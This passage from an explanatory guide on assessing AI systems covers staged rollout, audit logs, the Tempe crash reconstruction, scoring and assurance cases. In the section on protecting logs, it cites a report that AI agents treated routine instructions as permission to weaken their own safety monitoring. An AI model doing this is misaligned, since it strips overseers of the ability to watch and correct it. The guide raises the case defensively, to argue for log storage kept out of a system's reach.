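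Hard stops need their own test before the software prescribes alone. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the software catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Real patients arrive too slowly to settle this, but the company can also test the software on 300 varied, made-up patients who should trigger a hard stop, including some who give contradictory answers. Catching all 300 would put the miss rate for such patients below 1%.

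In the second stage, a doctor can only reverse a wrong prescription, not prevent it. It then matters a great deal whether the review is daily or weekly, because with a weekly review a patient might use an unsuitable cream for six days before anyone looks. Evidence for this stage should include the time from the prescription to the doctor's review, and from the review to the patient hearing about it. If none of the 500 patients suffered serious harm, the rule of three would put the rate of such harm below 0.6%. That may be low enough for a skin cream, but it wouldn't be for a heart drug.

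Six hundred patients may also include very few from some groups. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, and fewer than 2% of Utah's people are Black, so the first two stages might include only about ten Black patients. The state has already dealt with a similar problem in the Doctronic pilot. The whole pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions, but the state now requires 250 within each group of medications. Nolla's software could advance separately for each range of skin tones, once enough patients in that range had used it.

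By the third stage there is no override for most patients. If the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, doctors checking a 10% sample will see one of the ten on average, and have a 35% chance of seeing none. Sampling can show that the error rate has risen, but it protects few of the patients affected. The third stage is justified only if the error rate from the earlier stages would be acceptable with nobody checking. Patients can still ask for a doctor at any hour, which helps those who realise that something is wrong.

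Every prescription goes out under the licence of a doctor who, at this stage, will not have seen most of them. That doctor passes the tracing test only if they understand the software's rules and have the power to change them or halt the pilot. The overseeing doctors' independence also matters, because Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of them. The state requires the company to report any severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors, and outside auditors are to examine the software's decisions. An assessor would want the same response if agreement fell or doctors started missing planted errors, so that full review could resume before a patient is harmed.

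## What must be logged so that a past decision can be reconstructed?

If one of Nolla's patients in Utah reacts badly to a cream in the eighth month of the pilot, the auditors will want to know what the patient told the software, which version chose the cream, and whether a doctor looked at the prescription. Nobody is likely to remember one case among so many, so the answers have to come from an *audit log*, an automatic, protected record of events in the system's operation.

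### Four levels of reconstruction

An investigator can reconstruct a decision at four levels. Take the X-ray of a patient who turned out to have a collapsed lung and who waited four hours for a radiologist:

| Level | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What did the system produce? | A score of 0.34 and no flag |
| Configuration | Which version and settings produced it? | Version 4.2, set to flag scores of 0.40 or more |
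| Human action | What did the person see and do? | The radiologist saw the image in its ordinary place and opened it after four hours |
| Reproduction | Does the same version give the same output for the same input? | A rerun gives 0.34 again |

Settings are easy to leave out of a log. Suppose a manager at the hospital had raised the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 to reduce false alarms, then lowered it a week later, and the log recorded neither change. An investigator who reran the image today would see the software flag it, and would probably conclude, wrongly, that the radiologist had ignored the flag or that the screen had failed to show it. The investigator couldn't detect the change from the version number, which was 4.2 throughout.

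### What the log has to contain

Each of these fields answers a question that an investigator of the four-hour wait might ask:

| Field | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Code for the patient and image | Whose X-ray does this output belong to? |
| Times of the input, the output and each human action | Did the radiologist open the image before or after the software had processed it? |
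| The input, or a link to it with its fingerprint | Did the software read this image or an earlier one of the same patient? |
| The score as well as the final output | Did the image narrowly miss the threshold? |
| Versions of the model and all other software involved | Did the fault arrive with an update? |
| Settings in force, and who changed them | Was the threshold the one the hospital had approved? |
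| What the screen showed | Could the radiologist have known about a flag? |
| Who reviewed the case and what they did | Did anyone override the software? |
| Errors and missing outputs | Did the software find nothing, or did it never read the image? |
| The eventual diagnosis | Was the output wrong? |

The log needs a separate entry when the software fails to process an image, because in the reading list that image looks the same as one the software processed and did not flag. CEN's draft logging standard covers this case because its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen.

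Any list of what to log will be incomplete if it is made in advance. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. It specifies three kinds of trigger for a log entry: normal operation, automated monitoring (for example, when an input falls outside the system's domain) and human oversight.

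An assessor can test a log by picking past decisions at random and asking the hospital's staff to reconstruct each one without help from the developers. Even if they reconstruct all 20 decisions in a sample of 20, up to 14% of all decisions could still be impossible to reconstruct, so a risky system needs a test with more decisions. The test should also include some overrides and some known errors, which a small random sample might miss.

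### Article 12 and the six-month rule

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help to:

- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- monitor the system after it goes on the market, which is the provider's job
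- monitor it in operation, which is the deployer's

The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

This minimum doesn't mention the similarity threshold. The test of the British police software showed that a lower threshold produces far more false matches, so an investigator who didn't know the threshold couldn't tell how reliable a match was. The minimum also leaves out searches that found nothing, so nobody could later check whom the system had missed. The article's general duties might still require a provider to log both, but the provider could dispute this.

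The EU AI Act requires providers (*Article 19*) and deployers (*Article 26*) to keep logs for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's intended purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Each must keep only the logs under its own control. If the X-ray company stores every log on its own servers, the hospital may have none to keep, so the hospital's contract should guarantee access to them.

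Keeping logs for six months is probably enough if the software looks for collapsed lungs, because a missed one should be discovered by then. Logs from software that looks for early lung cancer would have to be kept longer, because a missed tumour may not come to light for two years.

### The draft European logging standard

The draft standard prEN 18229-1, which CEN submitted for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, would tie the retention period to the kind of harm. The provider would have to list the situations in which the system could cause harm and compare them with a table of traceability levels. The table's first criterion is whether any of the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider would have to ensure that logs last until the harm can be identified and attributed, which could mean several years for the lung cancer software.

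The rule applies only to hazards that the provider has identified, so an overlooked hazard would not extend the period. A provider also saves money by judging a harm reversible. An assessor should therefore compare the provider's list of hazards with incident reports from similar systems.

For Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition doesn't mention the hospital or the patient. A log could satisfy it by showing that the approved version had processed only adults' emergency X-rays, without showing why one patient waited four hours. To explain the wait, the hospital would also need the log entries that record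 human actions.

The draft's purposes for logging closely follow those in Article 12. Its table of contents also lists clauses on protecting logs, on privacy and on continually reassessing which events to log. The last clause could help because developers don't know at the start which events will matter.

ISO/IEC 24970 supplies much of the technical detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) says that this international standard specifies the technology and CEN's draft European standard relates it to the AI Act. The draft cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which makes some or all of the international standard's content mandatory for anyone who follows the European one.

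Neither document was final in mid-2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft that spring, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government sheet from July, listed both as under development. The CEN standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the Act's first high-risk duties begin. Providers will have a presumption of conformity from the start only if the Commission reviews the standard within those six months.

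### Making the record reliable

Even a complete log can show events in the wrong order if the machines' clocks disagree. Suppose the software flags an image at 14:02 and a radiologist opens it at 14:04, on a workstation whose clock is three minutes slow. The log will show the image being opened at 14:01, and an investigator will conclude that the flag made no difference. All the machines should take their time from one source and record it in universal time, because local clocks in much of Europe repeat an hour every autumn. Under the ISO/IEC draft, providers should justify the accuracy of their time stamps. An ETSI draft on network management systems goes further and calls for monitoring every system clock and reporting any deviation.

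Version numbers can be wrong too, since a developer can change a file and forget to change its number. CEN's draft, for example, is numbered prEN 18229-1 on its title page but prEN 18226-1 in its page headers. A file fingerprint, like those used for datasets, avoids this problem.

To expose tampering, engineers can link the entries in a *hash chain*. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

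hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's stored fingerprint, and H is the function that computes fingerprints. If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000, the stored fingerprints of entries 500 to 1,000 will no longer match those recomputed from the log.

A person who controls the whole log could recompute all 501 fingerprints and hide the change. They could also delete the latest entries without detection, because a shortened chain is still consistent. The hospital can prevent both by sending the newest fingerprint to an outside body every midnight. Anyone who then changes an earlier day's entries will produce a chain that doesn't match the outside body's copy. The chain can't restore the original entry, so the hospital also needs a backup. It also can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

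The system should be able to add entries to its log but not change or delete them, and someone other than its operators should administer the storage. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. This is a good reason to keep logs out of a system's reach, and ETSI's draft likewise places write-only log storage outside the system.

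Separate storage can fill up or lose its connection. Under the ISO/IEC draft, providers should therefore specify what the system does when logging fails. The X-ray software could stop and leave the images in their order of arrival. A driverless car would need enough storage on board to keep recording until it had parked safely.

### When a rerun gives a different answer

Some systems give different outputs for the same input. A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. Developers can turn this randomness off or store the number that started the random sequence, but the output may still vary. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digit of a sum. That order can depend on how many other users' requests a server is handling. The tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and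 the rest of the text may then diverge.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave one language model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. When they changed the software so that the grouping of requests no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

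For such a system, the log has to contain the output itself, because a rerun may not recover it. It also has to contain the full input, including any hidden instructions and documents that the software added to the user's request. Reruns can still help estimate how often an error occurs. If a model that summarises X-ray reports leaves out a collapsed lung in 30 of 100 reruns, the true omission rate is probably between 22% and 40%, so the original omission was not a rare event.

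A deployer that uses another company's model over the internet can reconstruct a past decision only while the provider keeps the old version available. Its contract should guarantee access to that version for at least as long as the logs are kept.

### Reconstructing the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's log and cameras. Lidar, in this table, is a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

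| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | The software classifies the object as a vehicle, still stationary |
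| 3.9 | 44.8 | It predicts that the "vehicle" will travel along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The object becomes a stationary bicycle |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | The software predicts that the bicycle will travel along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The object becomes unknown again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
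| 1.2 | 43.2 | It becomes a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | – | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The log shows that the car detected Herzberg in good time but kept predicting her path wrongly. The predictions were wrong partly because the software was designed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as an object that had just appeared. Investigators needed both the log and knowledge of the software's design to find this fault.

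The log included the car's plans, which showed that 3.6 seconds before impact the software had planned to slow down for a right turn. The car therefore slowed from 44.7 to 40.5 mph before the software had done anything to protect Herzberg. If the log had contained only speeds, this would have looked like late braking.

Anyone can also use logged speeds and times to estimate what a different response would have achieved. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the software would not brake that hard if doing so could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second suppression began. Braking at that limit from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

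Uber supplied the evidence for the reproduction level. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the software as version 2018.071.3p1 and describes how Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that the newer software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. That version contained several changes, so the rerun doesn't show which one made the difference. A company's own rerun is also more convincing if the old version first repeats the failure on the same data.

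The investigators revised their account as they worked. Two months after the crash, Fortune (2018) reported their initial finding that the car first classified Herzberg as an unknown object and recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. According to the final report, the car first classified her as a vehicle and recognised that need 1.2 seconds before impact. Because of a communication delay, the data still don't show whether the car began its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

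### What the Tempe log could not show

The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The interface was a tablet, and its log shows that she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes, but she could have looked at it without touching it. The camera facing her was better evidence. The NTSB found that it showed her looking down 23 times in nearly three minutes, towards a spot below the tablet where she had put her phone.

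The phone was out of the camera's view. Police later obtained Hulu records showing that her account had been streaming a television programme until about the time of the crash. The records can't prove that she was watching rather than listening. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her, and it regarded such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias.

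The recordings also could not show what an attentive operator would have seen. Herzberg becomes visible on the forward video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggested. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* describes a re-enactment that Tempe police also staged, with the crash car and an officer holding a bicycle. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

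A log records what happened but not why. The NTSB's timeline doesn't show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Even the developers of a neural network may be unable to read the reason from its parameters. But an investigator who can reproduce the output can experiment. If the X-ray software flags a healthy patient, the investigator can cover parts of the image one at a time and see when the flag disappears.

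Experiments are harder to run on people than on software. The log may show that a radiologist opened an image for eight seconds and accepted the software's output, but not whether the radiologist looked carefully. Asking for a reason with every decision would produce a lot of hasty boilerplate, so it is probably better to interview the person soon after an incident.

### Privacy

Logs detailed enough to reconstruct decisions about patients contain patient data and records of doctors' work. The longer a hospital keeps these logs, the more of this information a thief or a curious employee can find.

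The hospital can reduce the risk by storing each X-ray's fingerprint and a link to the original instead of a second copy. But the fingerprint of a short fact, such as a date of birth, can reveal the fact. A century contains only about 36,500 dates, so anyone with a laptop could compute the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the fact before computing its fingerprint prevents this.

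Deleting a log entry to honour a patient's right to have data erased breaks the hash chain. One solution is to encrypt each patient's details with a separate key and chain the encrypted entries. Destroying the key then makes the details unreadable and leaves the chain intact.

The hospital can also keep different fields for different periods. Scores, versions and settings reveal little about a patient once the patient's code is removed, so the hospital could keep them for years and delete links to the images much sooner. It would still know how the software had been working but could no longer rerun a particular case, which may be too great a loss if the harm is slow to appear.

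Staff also need protection from misuse of the logs. A Swiss rule quoted by the FDPIC, the country's data protection commissioner, requires organisations to keep certain logs of personal data for at least a year, separately from the system that processes the data. The logs may be used only to check data protection and to keep the data secure, available and traceable. A hospital under such a rule couldn't use the log to rank its doctors by speed, a practice that would discourage overrides. Outside investigators' access needs limits as well. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the ISO/IEC draft allows third parties access only if they can store the logs securely and delete them when they are no longer needed.

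### Cost

The X-ray software's logs would fit on an ordinary hard drive. If each image takes up 10 megabytes, 50 images a day come to about 180 gigabytes a year. But a car whose sensors produced one gigabyte a second would generate 3.6 terabytes an hour. The ISO/IEC draft notes that logging can also slow a system down, and it allows the choice of events to record to depend on the risk. The European Union's *Article 12 Logging* (2024), which applies to financial firms and is separate from Article 12 of the AI Act, similarly requires the level of detail to match the log's purpose.

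Logging only a sample of decisions saves space but doesn't suit reconstructing a particular one. A random 1% can be enough to track the average error rate, but there is a 99% chance that it won't include a given disputed decision.

Another way to save space is to overwrite old sensor data and permanently keep only the stretches around a trigger, such as hard braking. This works for crashes but can miss errors that the system doesn't recognise. A robotaxi that misjudges a stopped school bus may drive past it smoothly, without setting off any trigger. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded Waymo's violations. If a company overwrites its sensor data after 24 hours and the school district complains two days later, the data will be gone. The company should therefore keep sensor data for longer than complaints usually take to arrive.

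## How are the findings combined into a verdict?

Suppose an assessor has examined the X-ray software at the hospital that wants to send home patients the software doesn't flag. The statement of use is clear and the logs are good, but the doctor who reviews the discharges has about eight seconds per image. The managers want to know whether they can start. The assessor can add up scores, check each finding against a minimum, or write out the argument that the system is acceptable and see whether the findings support it.

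### Why an average can hide a failure

A weighted score gives each part of the assessment a mark *s* and a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1:

score = Σ wᵢ·sᵢ

Suppose the software scores 0.95 for purpose, 0.90 for data, 0.90 for subgroups and rare cases, 0.40 for human override and 0.90 for logs. With equal weights, the overall score is 0.81. If the pass mark is 0.80, the hospital can start sending patients home even though human override, the main safeguard, mostly doesn't work. The good logs will help an investigator explain afterwards what went wrong, but they won't protect those patients.

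The verdict also depends on weights that nobody can measure. If human override counted for 22% of the total instead of 20%, and the other parts shared the rest equally, the software would narrowly fail. It would also fail with a geometric mean, which multiplies the marks instead of adding them. A low mark then reduces the result more, to 0.77 in this case. If the mark for override rose to 0.50, the geometric mean would be 0.81 and the software would pass.

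The marks may measure different kinds of things. The 0.40 could be the share of planted errors that the doctor caught, while the 0.95 could be the share of a checklist that the company completed.

The same problem occurs within single metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that combined metrics make it harder to see which errors a developer has treated as important. The F1 score, for example, combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Software that finds 45 of 50 collapsed lungs and raises 95 false alarms has an F1 score of 0.47. Software that finds 24 and raises 27 false alarms scores 0.48, although it misses more than half of the patients.

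Scores are more useful for ranking products that have all met the necessary minimums, or for following one system from year to year.

### A scoring framework from 2025

*AI_TAF* (2025) presents a framework that scores the people behind a system as well as the system. A risk manager rates how well a team fits statements about qualities such as responsibility, resilience, collaboration and technical proficiency. The framework averages the ratings for each quality, and the organisation weights each average by how relevant it considers that quality. The total puts the team in a band, such as "high" or "moderate". The framework then uses the team's score to adjust the default risk estimate for each dataset, model or other asset the team looks after.

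Assessing the team makes sense because a test of the software can't show whether anyone is competent to oversee it. But an average can hide a serious weakness. With eight equally weighted qualities and a five-point scale, a team that scored 5 on seven of them and 1 on technical proficiency would average 4.5. The organisation also chooses the weights for its own team. And a capable team doesn't make the X-ray software better at reading portable images, so if a test has shown a fault, an assessor shouldn't lower a risk estimate because of the team's score. *AI_TAF* describes the scoring as heuristic and leaves its validation to future versions.

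Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, try to make self-assessment less subjective. They apply PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them, to the requirements in the EU expert group's assessment list and their components. They also use TrustRank, a variant that spreads trust outwards from pages that people have vetted. The algorithms apply the same rules to every system, but someone still has to decide which components are linked. Much of the subjective judgement therefore moves to this earlier step, where readers of the final score are less likely to notice it.

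### Minimum requirements

If every part needs at least 0.70, a mark of 0.40 for human override fails, whatever the other marks are. The hospital also learns what it has to fix. An assessor doesn't need marks for this and can instead name the findings that should stop deployment until someone fixes the problem or changes the use:

| Part | Question | Evidence required | Who holds it | Finding that should stop deployment |
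|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Could a test show the system falling short of its stated use? | Statement of use with exclusions and pass marks; sales material; observation of staff | Provider for the documents, deployer for actual use | There is no pass mark, or staff plan a use that the statement excludes |
| Data | Are the test data sound, and do they resemble the intended use? | Provenance record; relabelled sample; check for leakage; comparison with the deployer's own cases | Provider for the data, deployer for its mix of cases | Test cases leaked into training, or a condition the deployer meets every day is missing from the test |
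| Subgroups and rare cases | Does the system work well enough for each important group and in dangerous situations? | Results with counts and confidence intervals; targeted tests of rare cases | Provider, and deployer after a trial in shadow mode | A group falls clearly below its minimum, or a dangerous situation remains untested |
| Human override | Can a person catch and reverse an error before it does harm? | Share of planted errors caught; time per case; live demonstration | Mostly deployer | The safety of the use depends on a reviewer who lacks the time, information or power to step in |
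| Logs | Can someone reconstruct a past decision? | Reconstruction of sampled decisions; retention periods; protection against tampering | Whoever runs the storage, often the provider | Nobody can establish which version and settings produced a decision |

With too many minimums, even a good system would probably fail one by chance. It makes sense to limit the minimums to findings that could lead to serious harm and to report the rest as defects to repair.

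A system can also be unsafe even when each part passes its own test. Suppose the second hospital gives its doctor more time, and the doctor now catches 80% of the software's misses. The software finds 90% of collapsed lungs, so both meet their minimums. Among 1,000 patients, the software misses five collapsed lungs and the doctor catches four. One patient still goes home with a collapsed lung, and at 50 X-rays a day this happens about once every 20 days. The hospital can't tell from either test result whether it should accept that rate.

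### The Fraunhofer catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) offers one way to connect the separate findings. This catalogue for developers and outside assessors comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, a German applied research institute. It has six dimensions, each divided into risk areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Reliability, for example, covers normal cases, robustness, catching the model's errors, estimating uncertainty, and controlling changes over time.

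The assessor begins with a profile of the system, which describes its function, its intended context and its structure. The next steps could look like this for the autonomy and control dimension at the second hospital:

1. Protection needs. The assessor asks how much harm a failure in this dimension could do. The answer is a great deal, because the doctor is the last safeguard before a patient leaves. At the hospital that only reorders its list, the need would be lower.
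2. Risk analysis and objectives. One risk is that the doctor approves discharges without really looking. The objective is for the doctor to catch wrong discharges in time.
3. Criteria. The hospital turns the objective into something measurable, such as catching at least 80% of planted errors before the patient leaves.
4. Measures. The catalogue groups these under data, the AI component, its embedding in the surrounding software, and operation. For instance, the surrounding software could block the discharge letter until the doctor has opened the image, and the hospital could plant errors every month during operation.
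5. Overall judgement. The assessor decides whether the measures meet the criteria and what risk remains, first for each risk area and then for the whole dimension.

A final step is to consider all six dimensions together, because a measure that helps one can harm another. Recording how long the doctor looks at each image would make oversight easier to check, but it would also create more personal data to protect.

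This procedure avoids averaging and requires the assessor to explain how a measure should reduce a particular risk. But much depends on the first step, because a company can avoid a lot of work by understating the protection needs. Data also have no dimension of their own and instead appear among the measures in each one. If the test images come from the wrong kind of hospital, this fault undermines the findings on both fairness and reliability, but an assessor who works through the dimensions separately could treat it as two minor faults.

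### An assurance case for the X-ray software

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers have long written such arguments for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms, usually calling them "safety cases". The writer starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims that would together make it true. Each sub-claim needs evidence, and the writer records the doubts the evidence leaves.

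The first hospital uses the software only to reorder its reading list. The assessor cannot support the top claim that the software is acceptable for all adult emergency X-rays there, because its expected detection rate with this hospital's mix of machines is 88.8%, below the required 90%. The assessor could try the narrower claim that the software is acceptable if it reorders only images from fixed machines and leaves those from portable machines in order of arrival.

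Writing out the argument exposes a flaw in that plan. Flagged images from fixed machines would move ahead of the portable ones, so some of the hospital's sickest patients would wait longer than they did without the software. Someone using a checklist could easily miss this, because the software would be working as intended on the images it handled. If there are few enough portable images, the hospital could put all of them at the top of the list.

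The new top claim is that the hospital can acceptably use version 4.2 to reorder images from fixed machines, as long as it treats every portable image as urgent. The case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the flags only to order the list | Two weeks of observation in the emergency department | A new doctor may take an unflagged image as an all-clear |
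| The test result is sound | No patients in common with the training set; CT scans confirm a sample of labels | Patients who had CT scans were sicker than most |
| The software finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs on fixed machines | It found 161 of 170 (interval 90.2% to 97.2%) | The images came from other hospitals |
| The new order delays nobody dangerously | Waiting times recalculated from last year's reading lists | This winter may be busier |
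| Radiologists can open any image out of turn | Live demonstrations by day and by night | Nobody has tried it during a network failure |
| Staff can explain any long wait afterwards | They reconstructed 20 out of 20 sampled decisions | Up to 14% of decisions could still be impossible to reconstruct |

The assessor then asks which of these doubts would change the decision if justified. A lower detection rate on the hospital's own images would change it. The hospital could settle this doubt by running the software in shadow mode for 80 days, which would add about 120 true cases from its fixed machines. It can test the doubt about a network failure in an afternoon. The verdict might therefore be that the hospital can start using the flags after both checks, but must stop if a later check finds the detection rate clearly below 90%.

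An assurance case has no total score that a buyer can compare across products, and experts may disagree about whether its argument is convincing. It can also turn into advocacy, because the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that assuming the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case. A hospital can reduce this risk by asking someone outside the project to write the best argument against using the system.

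For a system that could injure someone, an assessor should check the minimums first, because there is little point in writing a long argument for a system that has failed one of them. The assurance case can then cover how the parts work together.

### Who sets the pass mark?

The 90% in the X-ray example came from the company that sells the software. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. The provider chooses the metrics, explains in its technical documentation why they are suitable, and decides what score is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the unfinished European standard on accuracy to help providers with procedure but leave the hard choices to them and, ultimately, to the enforcement authorities. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but the researchers could not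 find out whether anyone was working on them.

They argue that choosing a pass mark is a value judgement, because it means deciding how much harm is tolerable. Comparing the system with people doesn't avoid that judgement, since someone has to decide whether to compare it with an average expert or the best one. In their example, software that replaced dermatologists' yearly checks of patients at high risk of skin cancer would have to do better than the dermatologists, while software that only supplemented visits to a family doctor might be acceptable with a lower score. If the software does something nobody did before, there is nothing to compare it with. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that one might sometimes demand more of software than of people, for instance because its decisions can be harder to contest.

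A pass mark also implies how many errors of one kind are acceptable to avoid one of another kind. Suppose the X-ray software finds 45 of 50 collapsed lungs with 95 false alarms at one threshold, and 42 with 40 false alarms at a stricter one. A hospital that chooses the first accepts 55 more false alarms to find three more patients, or about 18 for each. Statistics can't settle whether 18 is too many. Some people would also reject the calculation itself. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, it is ethically controversial to assume that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service in a single number.

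Even with a fixed pass mark, someone has to decide how to treat uncertainty. The software found 185 of the 200 collapsed lungs in its company's test, or 92.5%, with a confidence interval from 88.0% to 95.4%. If the pass mark is 90%, the software passes if only the measured result has to reach it, but fails if the whole interval has to.

The company benefits from a low pass mark, but missed cases harm patients. The hospital should therefore consult its doctors and patients, set its own pass mark, and write down its reasons before anyone sees the results. People who disagree will then know who chose the mark and can challenge the reasons.

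### Who carries out the assessment?

Auditors distinguish three kinds of audit. In a first-party audit, the X-ray company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer such as the hospital examines the company, and in a third-party audit, an independent body does. Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the European quality-management standard, an audit by an outside firm can count as internal if the firm works on the company's behalf. A customer who hears that "external experts" assessed a product should therefore ask who chose the questions and who could have withheld the report.

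Most providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act may assess their own systems if they keep detailed technical documentation. Some need a *notified body*, an organisation designated by a member state to check products before sale. In the Act's 2024 version, providers of biometric systems could choose self-assessment only if they had applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Most of the standards are still missing, so that option is largely unavailable in practice for now.

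Self-assessment is cheap, and the provider already has the code, the data and the people who understand them. But the provider also wants to sell the product, which could bias its assessment. Once the high-risk duties apply, national authorities will be able to check the provider's work and impose fines of up to €15 million, or more for very large companies. However, an authority will look closely only if it suspects a problem, and a missed collapsed lung may look like an ordinary medical error.

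An independent assessor has less reason to be lenient, though the provider usually chooses and pays the assessor. The assessor also sees only what the contract allows. Independence matters most when errors can cause serious harm and the people affected cannot notice them, as with the patients the second hospital wants to send home.

### What the quality-management standard covers

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is a documented way of running the company so that its products meet the rules. The standard EN 18286 supports this article. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

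The October 2025 draft, which the committee revised before publication, covers managers' responsibilities, staff competence, the design and testing of systems, data management, suppliers, changes to systems, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It defines quality as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. An annex describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights, but providers don't have to follow it. A medical device company that already has a quality system can add the missing elements instead of building a second one.

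The standard changes less for a hospital choosing X-ray software than CEN-CENELEC suggests when it says the standard "changes everything". An auditor using it would check whether the company has a procedure for testing each new version and follows it. The auditor would not certify that version 4.2 finds 90% of collapsed lungs on portable machines. A company can follow a careful procedure and correctly record a poor result, or it can set its pass mark too low and always meet it.

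The certificate is still useful evidence, because provenance records and change logs are more believable if someone has checked the process that produces them. But the certificate can't replace test results for the intended use.

### What independent assessors lack

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies offering AI assurance in the UK, which together contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of that market. The department thought the market could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were removed.

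The roadmap identifies several things that independent assessors lack, including an agreed measure of good work. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that it is unclear which standards assessors should meet, and that the UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, has not accredited the existing certifications for AI assurance. A hospital that receives two conflicting reports on the same software therefore has little basis for judging which assessor is more competent.

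Assessors also have trouble finding qualified staff, because few people combine the necessary knowledge of machine learning, law and ethics, data governance and technical standards. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that the roadmap also identifies difficulties in getting access to information and keeping up with the pace of change in AI.

In a roadmap, the UK government committed to a framework of the skills assessors need, a fund for new assessment methods, and a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession. The roadmap also considers three ways to raise quality. *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, in the newsletter wildandempty, summarises them as credentials for individuals, certification of assessment methods and accreditation of firms. The government that published these plans left office in 2026.

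All three would help a hospital choose an assessor, but none would require the X-ray company to share its files. A well-qualified assessor from an accredited firm still couldn't check for leakage without the training images, or reconstruct a decision without the logs. The consortium was also meant to work on access to information, but according to the newsletter, the roadmap doesn't propose regulating AI products. For now, a hospital has the best chance of securing that access before it signs the purchase contract, while the company still wants the sale.

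## Do these assessments predict how systems behave in use?

An assessment made before deployment predicts how a system will behave in use, and researchers can check that prediction by measuring the same system again once people rely on it. They have done this most thoroughly for a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. For most AI medical devices, there is too little public information to make this comparison. A New York City law on hiring software shows what happens when companies decide for themselves whether they need an assessment.

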